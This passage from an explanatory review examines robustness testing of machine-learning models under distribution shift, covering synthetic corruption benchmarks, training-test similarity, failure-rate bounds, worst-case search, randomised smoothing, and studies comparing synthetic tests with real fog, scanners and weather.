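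| Training method | Small network, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | ResNet-50, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup (blends training images) | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD (discourages features that reveal the noise level) | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| VREx (evens out the loss across noise levels) | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
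| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

None of these methods prevents the fall, and their ranking changes from step to step. Among the small networks, CAD leads Mixup by one point at step 4 but trails it by five at step 5 and by 11 at step 6. A method's advantage also depends on the network. VREx beats ordinary training by 12 points in the small network at step 4 and trails it by 33 in the ResNet-50.

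Li and colleagues found the same pattern with small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They darkened the photographs step by step while adding more shot noise, because real photographs taken in poor light are darker and noisier. Larger networks and networks trained on more noise levels did better, but their performance still fell suddenly.

To look for a cause, they used GradCAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture with the most influence on a network's answer, to compare the ordinary network with the CAD network that held up best in their worst conditions. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, but the ordinary network relied on small local details, while the CAD network relied more on the digit's overall shape. Noise destroys small details first, so the ordinary network's accuracy stays high while enough of them survive and collapses once they stop being informative. This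 explanation fits the curves well, though it rests on heat maps of a few example digits from two networks. A more direct test would damage the local details and leave the overall shape intact.

If the explanation is right, the breaking point depends on which features a network has learned and how fast the change destroys them. Neither can be inferred from the network's accuracy under milder changes. Li and colleagues therefore expect networks to fail much earlier, or more abruptly, on some other tasks.

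### Training on strong changes

Training a model on the strongest change available, such as thick fog, may not prepare it for weaker ones, such as haze. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks on clean images plus images changed at one chosen strength, and the result depended on the kind of change.

The assumption held for noisy digits, where networks trained on strong noise also did well under milder noise. It failed for rotated digits. Networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits didn't reliably handle the angles in between, and at the smallest angles they could do worse than networks trained without any rotated digits. With darkened photographs, training at step 5 protected the networks against milder darkness, but training at step 10 made them significantly worse on mildly darkened photographs and even on unaltered ones.

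A plausible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a heavily noisy digit can only be recognised by its overall shape, which is still visible under light noise. A network trained on digits turned by 80 degrees learns little about digits turned by 20, because the strokes point in different directions. The darkest photographs may show so little that the network learns clues that are useless in better light. Whatever the reason, a tester can't assume that a model that passes at a high strength will also pass at lower ones, and has to test those as well.

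### Large pre-trained models

In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested CLIP. They kept its image features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on them, using clean digits. This did as well on clean digits as a network trained from scratch, but at the first step of noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP dropped more than 40 points further than that network did.

They suspect that Gaussian noise is rare in CLIP's training data. Tests with rotation, which is more common in ordinary pictures, gave some support for this. CLIP was only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. Training the linear classifier on mildly altered digits as well sometimes made it much more robust.

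The comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage because its features stayed fixed, while the networks trained from scratch could adjust all of theirs to digits. In a second comparison, using photographs of 15 kinds of bird, networks pre-trained on ImageNet withstood noise and low resolution better than CLIP did. But the photographs came from ImageNet, so those networks had already learned the same classes. The results show that large-scale pre-training doesn't guarantee robustness in a new task. They are weaker evidence of how CLIP would do after full retraining, or of how the much larger models of 2026 would do.

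### A different kind of change

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on altered photographs of 16 kinds of object. A network trained on one kind of alteration did much better than human observers on that kind. It usually gained little on kinds it had not been trained on, and on some of them it did worse than a network trained on unaltered photographs.

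The most surprising pair was two types of noise that look similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either type performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of alteration didn't make networks accurate on a kind they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on all their alterations except uniform noise and another on all except salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on the eight kinds they had trained on, but only 11–14% on the one left out. A network trained on the left-out noise gets above 70%, so the pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

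A robotics experiment from September 2026 shows that the problem persists in newer systems. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps using a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view. They trained a standard controller with one kind of camera fault at a time and then tested it on four:

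- flying pixels: 10% of the pixels show a random distance
- Gaussian noise: every distance is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 15 cm
- dropout: patches covering 20% of the pixels are missing
- vine: a strip, like a hanging plant close to the camera, covers part of the view in 20% of the frames

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached all eight of its checkpoints.

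| Fault in training | No fault | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Dropout | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Dropout | 77.9 | 35.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 41.3 |
| Vine | 88.3 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 83.0 |

Training on flying pixels protects the robot almost completely against Gaussian noise, which also disturbs distances all over the image. But training on the vine lowers the robot's average success rate under the other three faults from 17% to 10%. A tester who tried only flying pixels and Gaussian noise on the second controller would have seen two excellent results without learning that dropout stops it in 87% of runs.

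A controller's design can matter more than which faults it was trained on. Kirdwichai and colleagues built a different controller, REDACT, with a deeper image network and a gate that discards parts of the view whose predictions disagree with the rest. Trained only on faultless images, it succeeded in 74% of runs, averaged over the four faults, while the standard controllers succeeded in 37% under faults they hadn't trained on. The gate needs no examples of faults, but it can miss a fault that shifts the whole view together, because the parts may still agree. The number of regions it marked as suspicious was no better than guessing at telling images with Gaussian noise from clean ones. The robot still coped with that noise, even with the gate switched off, so its success there came from the image network.

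*AR2* (2025) reports better transfer from a method that repairs an image network's weakness to one kind of change at a time. On CIFAR-10-C, repairing the weakness to one kind preserved or improved robustness to the other kinds in 96.7% of cases. Of the seven cases where robustness fell, six came from repairs for contrast and one from a repair for fog. However, all these kinds of change belong to a single benchmark, and several closely resemble each other, such as its different types of noise and blur.

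### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest that a network copes with a new change to the extent that something in its training looked similar, which would explain most of these results. They started from an experiment in which networks trained on overlaid copies of a picture that had been shifted and rotated did much better on pictures with motion blur, although none of the training pictures had been blurred. Overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like a blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better on the blurred pictures.

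To measure similarity, they describe each change t by its average effect on the features that a trained network computes:

f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ],

where h(x) is the network's list of features for picture x. The distance between a training scheme and a test change c is then the distance from c to the closest of many changes a that the scheme can produce:

d = min over a of | f(a) − E[f(c)] |.

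The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise was low unless the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They calculated this distance for 512 training schemes and compared it with the error of a network trained under each. For 12 of the 15 kinds of change in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to the test change generally gave lower errors. Brightness was one exception, perhaps because the features represent it badly.

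The two noises that Geirhos and colleagues used seem alike to people but evidently were not alike for the networks, so calling two changes "similar" can mislead. Mintun and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own measure of distance, which put a new type of noise far from impulse noise although the two are conceptually close. Training still helped with the new noise. The distance is therefore a useful guide to which untested changes are risky, but a small distance doesn't prove that a result will carry over.

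### When models have trained on the test's changes

A published benchmark such as ImageNet-C can only apply a few kinds of change, which stand in for all the changes a model might meet. Once developers train on those kinds or similar ones, the score no longer measures how a model handles something new. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers to leave the exact fifteen kinds out of training, but this isn't enough, because training on overlaid copies of an image can take the place of training on blur.

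Mintun and colleagues measured how much of the reported progress depended on this. They created 30 new kinds of change and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table shows the error rates (in per cent) of networks trained with popular methods of altering the training pictures, and the improvement over ordinary training (in percentage points).

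| Training pictures | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new kinds | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on the new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, look equally good on ImageNet-C. On new kinds of alteration, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on altered training pictures showed no consistent loss on the new set, so the new set isn't simply harder.

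The average also hides large differences between kinds of change. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one new type of noise, but by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles". With another ten kinds, the ranking might have been different. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating the kinds of change themselves as data, using some for training, others for tuning and a dissimilar group for the final test. The four extra kinds that come with ImageNet-C for tuning don't suit the final test, since they resemble the fifteen in the benchmark.

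The problem is harder to control with models trained on pictures from the web, because nobody chose which changes to include. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a very large collection of web pictures, for the changes in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed examples. They conclude that a good score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model was trained on similar pictures. They didn't count how common the examples are, but Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share could be enough to raise the score.

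Their replacement benchmark uses six changes that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Measured by FID in the features of a CLIP network, the new images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against about 40). To check that the images were still recognisable, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on training photographs with the same six changes. These are its accuracies in per cent.

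| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes laid on top | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers laid on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Unaltered photographs | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the average over the six changes from 57% to 88%. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the model was exceptionally robust, when it had only been trained on the changes used to test it. Li, Klein and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on their changes, but this can't protect the benchmark forever, because published images can end up in the next collection of web data.

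Some of their results are more encouraging about untested changes. The best of the 58 vision models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the six changes, although those changes were probably absent from the models' training data. Familiarity with the test therefore can't explain all the progress since 2018, when people were still far ahead on most of the changes tested by Geirhos and colleagues. According to the newer study, the models seem to recognise objects differently from people, probably in part by using clues in the background. A different change could remove those clues while leaving a person's view of the object intact.

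### A test without failures

Suppose a model gets all 1,000 altered photographs in a test right. If its true failure rate on such photographs is p, the probability of n independent draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 1,000 the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If it were higher, a perfect run would happen less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Very low rates need very large tests, and it takes about three million draws without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million.

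The formula works only if the draws are independent. A test of 200 photographs at five fog levels has 1,000 images, but if a model tends to fail on all versions of a photograph or none, the test amounts to 200 draws and the bound is 1.5%. The formula also stops working if the developer repairs the model after every failure and runs the same images again, because the model will eventually get a perfect score whatever its true failure rate.

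Even a valid bound applies to an average over the inputs the generator produces. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a test set in which people appear in a small fraction of the pictures, so mistakes about people hardly affect the score. If people appear in 1% of the 1,000 photographs, the model has passed about ten pictures of people, and ten successes only show that its failure rate on them is below 26%.

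A tester can sometimes extend the bound to other conditions. If no input is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times as high, or 3% in this example. No such factor exists for inputs that the generator never produces, so a test with fog at levels 1 to 3 gives no bound for level 4.

The bound also does not apply across kinds of change. Suppose a model showed no serious drop in performance on any of the fifteen kinds in ImageNet-C. Even if someone had drawn those fifteen at random from a complete list of possible kinds, the model could still fail on up to 18% of the list. No such list exists, and Hendrycks and Dietterich picked the kinds by hand.

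### Searching for the worst case

Instead of drawing altered inputs at random, a tester can search for the ones that do the most damage. Let P be the distribution of the original data and ε a limit on how far the altered data may move away from it. With the Wasserstein distance W₂, the cost of turning one distribution into another, the worst-case risk is

R_ε(f) = max over Q with W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε of E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from Q.

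In the usual version, the inputs may move but each keeps its original answer. The limit applies to the average squared distance moved, so the search can leave most inputs unchanged and use all the allowed movement on the few that the model is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose a loan model uses only an applicant's debt ratio and rejects anyone above 0.40. Below that threshold, each interval of 0.01 contains 1% of the applicants. With ε = 0.02, raising everyone's ratio by 0.02 uses the full allowance and changes the decision for 2% of the applicants. A search for the worst case would move only applicants just below the threshold, each just far enough to cross it. If it moves everyone within a distance a of the threshold, the average squared move across all applicants is a³/3. Setting this equal to 0.02² gives a = 0.106, so the decision changes for 10.6% of the applicants. The two altered tables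 are equally far from the original, but the second changes about five times as many decisions.

For models with many inputs, the search uses an equivalent form of the problem:

R_ε(f) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε² + E[ max over x′ of ( ℓ(f(x′), Y) − γ|x′ − X|² ) ] }, with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The number γ sets the penalty for moving an input. For each original X, the program looks for an altered input x′ that increases the loss by more than the penalty for the move, and then adjusts γ until the moves fit the allowance. In the loan example, γ is about 89, so the penalty for moving a distance a is about 89 × a². This penalty reaches 1, the loss from one wrong decision, at a distance of 0.106.

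Monteiro and Loubes introduce their testing bench as a tool of this type, which finds the "worst-case or most influential" distribution within a given distance. But their experiments use the uniform shift of a column described earlier, which corresponds to the first change in the loan example, and don't search for the worst case. To make columns comparable, they vary a parameter τ from −1 to 1 in 21 settings. The column's average moves from the column's 5th percentile at τ = −1, through its actual value at 0, to the column's 95th percentile at τ = 1.

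The first experiment used a census table of 48,842 people and models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. As the average age rose, the models predicted that more people earned above this amount, until the average reached almost 50. Shifting either age or years of education to the ends of its range changed nearly 10% of the predictions. In a second experiment, brightening pictures of clothes changed almost 20% of a small network's answers, while darkening them made little difference. Some of the changed predictions may be correct.

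The bench is useful for finding which features a model responds to, and in which direction. But a flat curve doesn't bound the worst case, because a model can be steady when everyone in a table gets ten years older and still fail when a few people change a lot. Monteiro and Loubes also show that a shift can make a model look fairer. Raising the average capital gain in the census table brought the rates of positive predictions for women and men closer together, although the model hadn't changed. Someone who wanted the model to pass a fairness check could submit the shifted table.

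A real search for the worst case also has limits. Any damaging distribution it finds proves a weakness, since anyone can run the model on it and count the errors. If it finds none, the worst-case risk may still be high, because the program has tried only some of the permitted inputs. Most searches follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the input would affect the loss. For the loan model, the gradient is zero for nearly every applicant, because the decision doesn't change until the ratio crosses 0.40. A gradient search would therefore report no weakness, even though input changes worked out by hand can alter 10.6% of the model's decisions. Networks have smoother outputs, but a search can still stop at a minor peak in the loss and miss a higher one nearby. Attackers succeeded against Adversarial Logit Pairing, the defence mentioned at the beginning, after its developers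 had presented it as protection.

The worst case also depends on ε, which rarely has an obvious value, and on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. If an applicant whose debt ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.41 has become a bad risk, the search counts a correct rejection as an error.

### Guarantees within a radius

Randomised smoothing replaces the search with a proof. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every input within the distance

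R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof works because moving the input by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and f must give mostly the same answers on two clouds that overlap heavily. After the move, the leading answer still has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − δ/σ), and the runner-up has at most Φ(−1.28 + δ/σ). Both bounds reach 0.5 at δ = 0.64, the smallest distance at which the runner-up could tie with the leading answer. The proof doesn't depend on how f works or on a search that could miss something.

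The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling, and the 3/n bound applies exactly here because the tester's own program generates the noise. If f answers "bus" on all 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.4. Within that radius, g's answer is guaranteed not to change, but it may be wrong, and the original classifier f may still change its answer.

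A radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changing all of them by the same amount c moves the picture by 388c. The guarantee then covers changes of up to 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. These changes lie outside it:

| Change to the picture | Approximate distance |
|---|---|
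| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 |
| A grey X-ray of the same size becomes brighter by 1% of the full range | 2.2 |
| One snowflake, 10 by 10 pixels, brightens what is behind it by half the range | 8.7 |
| Gaussian noise at level 1 of ImageNet-C | 31 |

A new scanner changes the brightness or contrast of the whole image, and snow adds many flakes, so both move a picture far beyond the radius even when a person can still read it easily. More smoothing noise would enlarge the radius if p_A stayed the same. But with p_A at 0.9, a radius of 31 would require a σ about 24 times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything in a picture with that much noise.

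Even without that obstacle, a larger radius would be wrong. In the example from the discussion of realism, a stroke of ten white pixels turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, which is at a distance of 3.2 from the original. The same 1 on a slightly lighter background is at a distance of 4.0. A guarantee wide enough to cover the harmless change in background would also require the classifier to label the 7 as a 1.

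Guarantees exist for other sets of changes, but each depends on a limit set in advance. Kirdwichai and colleagues discuss PatchGuard, an image-classification defence whose guarantee covers any alteration inside a patch of limited size. They point out that this limit is hard to set for a walking robot, because sensor noise, plants in front of the camera and unfamiliar surroundings can affect any part of the view or all of it.

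## Whether results on synthetic inputs predict results on real ones

Hospitals and carmakers can't use a guarantee that holds within a small radius of an input to predict how a classifier will do on a new scanner or in real fog. They have to rely on a synthetic test and assume that its results carry over to real inputs. Researchers can check this assumption by running the same models on synthetic and real versions of a shift.

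### Direction, size and ranking

Suppose a carmaker runs three synthetic fog tests on four models and later measures their accuracy in real fog. The upper rows give each model's change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the lower rows compare each test's results with the real changes.

| | Real fog | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | −1 | −11 | +6 |
| Model B | −8 | −2 | −9 | +2 |
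| Model C | −12 | −3 | −12 | −2 |
| Model D | −16 | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| Right direction | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 7.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Pearson's r | | 1 | −0.42 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the synthetic change x and the real change y. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line:

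r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

Test 1 ranks the models correctly but shows only a quarter of each model's real fall. Test 2 has the smallest error because it correctly predicts the average fall of ten points, but a carmaker who relied on it would choose model D, which does worst in real fog. Test 3 also ranks the models correctly, but it predicts that two of them will improve.

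How closely synthetic results need to match real ones depends on the decision. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats ranking models in the right order as the minimum for a synthetic benchmark, even if the scores themselves are off. That is enough for a developer choosing between models, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know how much its performance will fall.

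### Effective robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy after a shift is easier than ranking them by how much accuracy they lose, because a model that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem by comparing two models, one that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted photographs, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses five.

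Their solution is to ask whether a model does better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They took 78 ImageNet models with no special training for robustness and fitted a line β that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard one. (The line is straight after both accuracies p are converted to log(p/(1 − p)).) The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the line:

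ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the standard accuracy and acc₂ the accuracy after the shift. If the line predicted 69% for the first model and 79% for the second, their effective robustness would be +6 and −3 points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

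### The dispute over ImageNet

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions to see whether models that were unusually robust to synthetic changes were also unusually robust on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For average accuracy on noise, blur and similar changes, the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. They concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

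This is weaker evidence against synthetic tests than it first seems. ImageNetV2 isn't a collection of noisy or blurred photographs, so there was no particular reason to expect a noise test to predict results on it. There was also little to predict, since even the best of the accurate models were only one or two points above the line. Results on some single changes, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated better with results on natural shifts than the average over all changes did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on the real photographs, so the correlation doesn't mean that making a model robust to a synthetic change will make it robust to natural ones.

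In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues replied with new sets of real photographs. One set contains 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr, collected to check ImageNet-C's synthetic blur. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry pictures. Hendrycks co-created ImageNet-C and so had an interest in the answer, but the comparison is fair because it sets synthetic blur against real blur. However, it covers only one family of changes, and it shows which methods help, not how much accuracy falls.

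Two of their other datasets show how far this agreement extends. One is ImageNet-R, the drawings and other renditions mentioned earlier. The other contains photographs of shopfronts, which the networks had to sort by type of business after training on pictures from North America. The table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on different kinds of altered pictures.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Shops in North America | Shops in France |
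|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment and AugMix, which both improve results on ImageNet-C, also lower the error on renditions by five or six points. Neither makes much difference on images from France, where the error roughly doubles whichever training method is used. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these methods help with changes in texture and fine detail but not with changes such as different architectural styles. They also cite an analysis that attributes most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to a statistical bias in how its photographs were selected, and estimates the true drop at 3.6 points instead of 11 to 14.

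The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix was 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R. So a synthetic test can predict the effect of a real change that damages pictures in a similar way, which fits the previous section's evidence on similarity between training and test changes. But an average over noise, blur and fog doesn't measure robustness in general.

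### When ordinary accuracy already predicts the ranking

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared each model's held-out accuracy with its accuracy on shifted data. They transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function from the smoothing formula, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

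| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | newly collected photographs of the same classes | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | synthetic brightness changes | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | cameras in other places | 0.881 |
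| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | cameras in other places | 0.536 |

In most rows, held-out accuracy ranks the models almost perfectly. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and held-out accuracy can predict large differences without helping anyone choose between nearly equal models. It couldn't identify which of fifty copies of a ResNet coped best with altered photographs, but the scores of those copies differed by only about a tenth of a point.

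The linear relation between accuracy before and after the shift doesn't hold in some cases, including synthetic Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17, where models must find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with better held-out scores do worse after the shift.

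Held-out scores are therefore a baseline for synthetic tests. Where they closely predict performance on shifted data, a synthetic test that ranks models correctly may add no new information. A good synthetic test would be most valuable for shifts like the one between hospitals, where held-out scores are poor predictors.

### Street scenes in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the effects of synthetic changes and real conditions on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They applied ImageNet-C's fifteen kinds of change, at severity level 3, to one set of street scenes. The real images came from ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. For each pairing of synthetic and real images, they correlated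 the models' scores on the two sets.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic changes are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The other rows don't support this for fog or darkness. The weak result for night is expected, since ImageNet-C's brightness change makes pictures lighter. It is harder to explain why synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the photograph, predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does.

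Part of the 0.759 correlation may also reflect general model quality, because the correlations compare scores rather than drops from the clean score. A model that labels streets well in any weather will do well on both sets. Effective robustness was meant to correct for this, and repeating the analysis with each model's distance from a fitted line would show how much of the correlation remains.

The choice of models can raise a correlation too. *GraphUniverse* (2025), which generates synthetic networks of linked items, leaves simple baseline models out of its main comparison with real data because they inflate the agreement. A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the five best models on real data come second, fifth, third, first and fourth on the synthetic test. The rank correlation is

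1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6·20 / (5·24) = 0,

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models. Adding two poor models that come sixth and seventh on both tests raises it to 1 − 6·20 / (7·48) = 0.64, although the synthetic test is still useless for choosing among the good ones.

A test that is too easy can also distort the ranking of models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that the tested models' scores hardly differed. The models' ranking on these questions had a correlation of 0.753 with their ranking on human-written ones, which the paper calls odd. The paper recommends checking question-writing models against real datasets before using them.

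### Counterfactual scans against real ones

At Imperial College London, Stammel and colleagues tested whether their counterfactual images, which change the scanner type or recorded sex but largely keep the patient's anatomy, predict what happens on real images. They used two collections:

- PadChest has more than 160,000 chest X-rays. The team trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on images from one scanner manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on the other. They did the same with patients' recorded sex, and with both changes at once.
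- EMBED has more than 290,000 mammograms. Here the classifiers sorted breast density into four classes. The team trained them on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on three others.

They trained three architectures, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, with three random seeds each.

In practice, changing the scanner often means changing the patients as well. To limit this, Stammel and colleagues sampled the real X-rays so that age and pneumonia were distributed as in the original test set, and matched the mammograms by breast density. Each counterfactual set had the same number of images and the same mix of answers as the matched real set. Some of these sets contain few patients with the disease. For example, 121 of the 6,179 X-rays in the Philips set show pneumonia.

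The comparison also included five fixed alterations: gamma correction (which brightens or darkens mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. For every test, the team measured how much a classifier's performance changed from the original test set. They used AUC for mammograms and, for X-rays, average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks X-rays with pneumonia above the others. The table compares the changes in performance on synthetic inputs with those on real ones.

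| Shift | Classifier–shift pairs | Counterfactual: r | τ | Right direction | Best fixed alteration: r | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| X-rays, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| X-rays, both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammograms, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | weaker | weaker |

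Classifiers did substantially worse than usual on real images from Philips scanners but better than usual on those from IDC scanners. The counterfactual images reproduced both changes, whereas the fixed alterations underestimated the fall and missed the improvement. Changes in recorded sex had smaller and more variable effects. Performance fell when classifiers trained on women's X-rays were tested on men's, and the counterfactual images reflected this better than the fixed alterations did. For classifiers trained on men's X-rays and tested on women's, none of the synthetic tests tracked the real changes consistently.

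The sizes are less one-sided. This table gives the mean absolute error of each predicted change, on a scale where perfect performance is 1.

| Target images | Counterfactual | Five fixed alterations |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041–0.045 |
| X-rays, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031–0.086 |
| X-rays, men | 0.013 | 0.018–0.027 |
| X-rays, women | 0.011 | 0.017–0.037 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013–0.019 |
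| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004–0.006 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033–0.040 |

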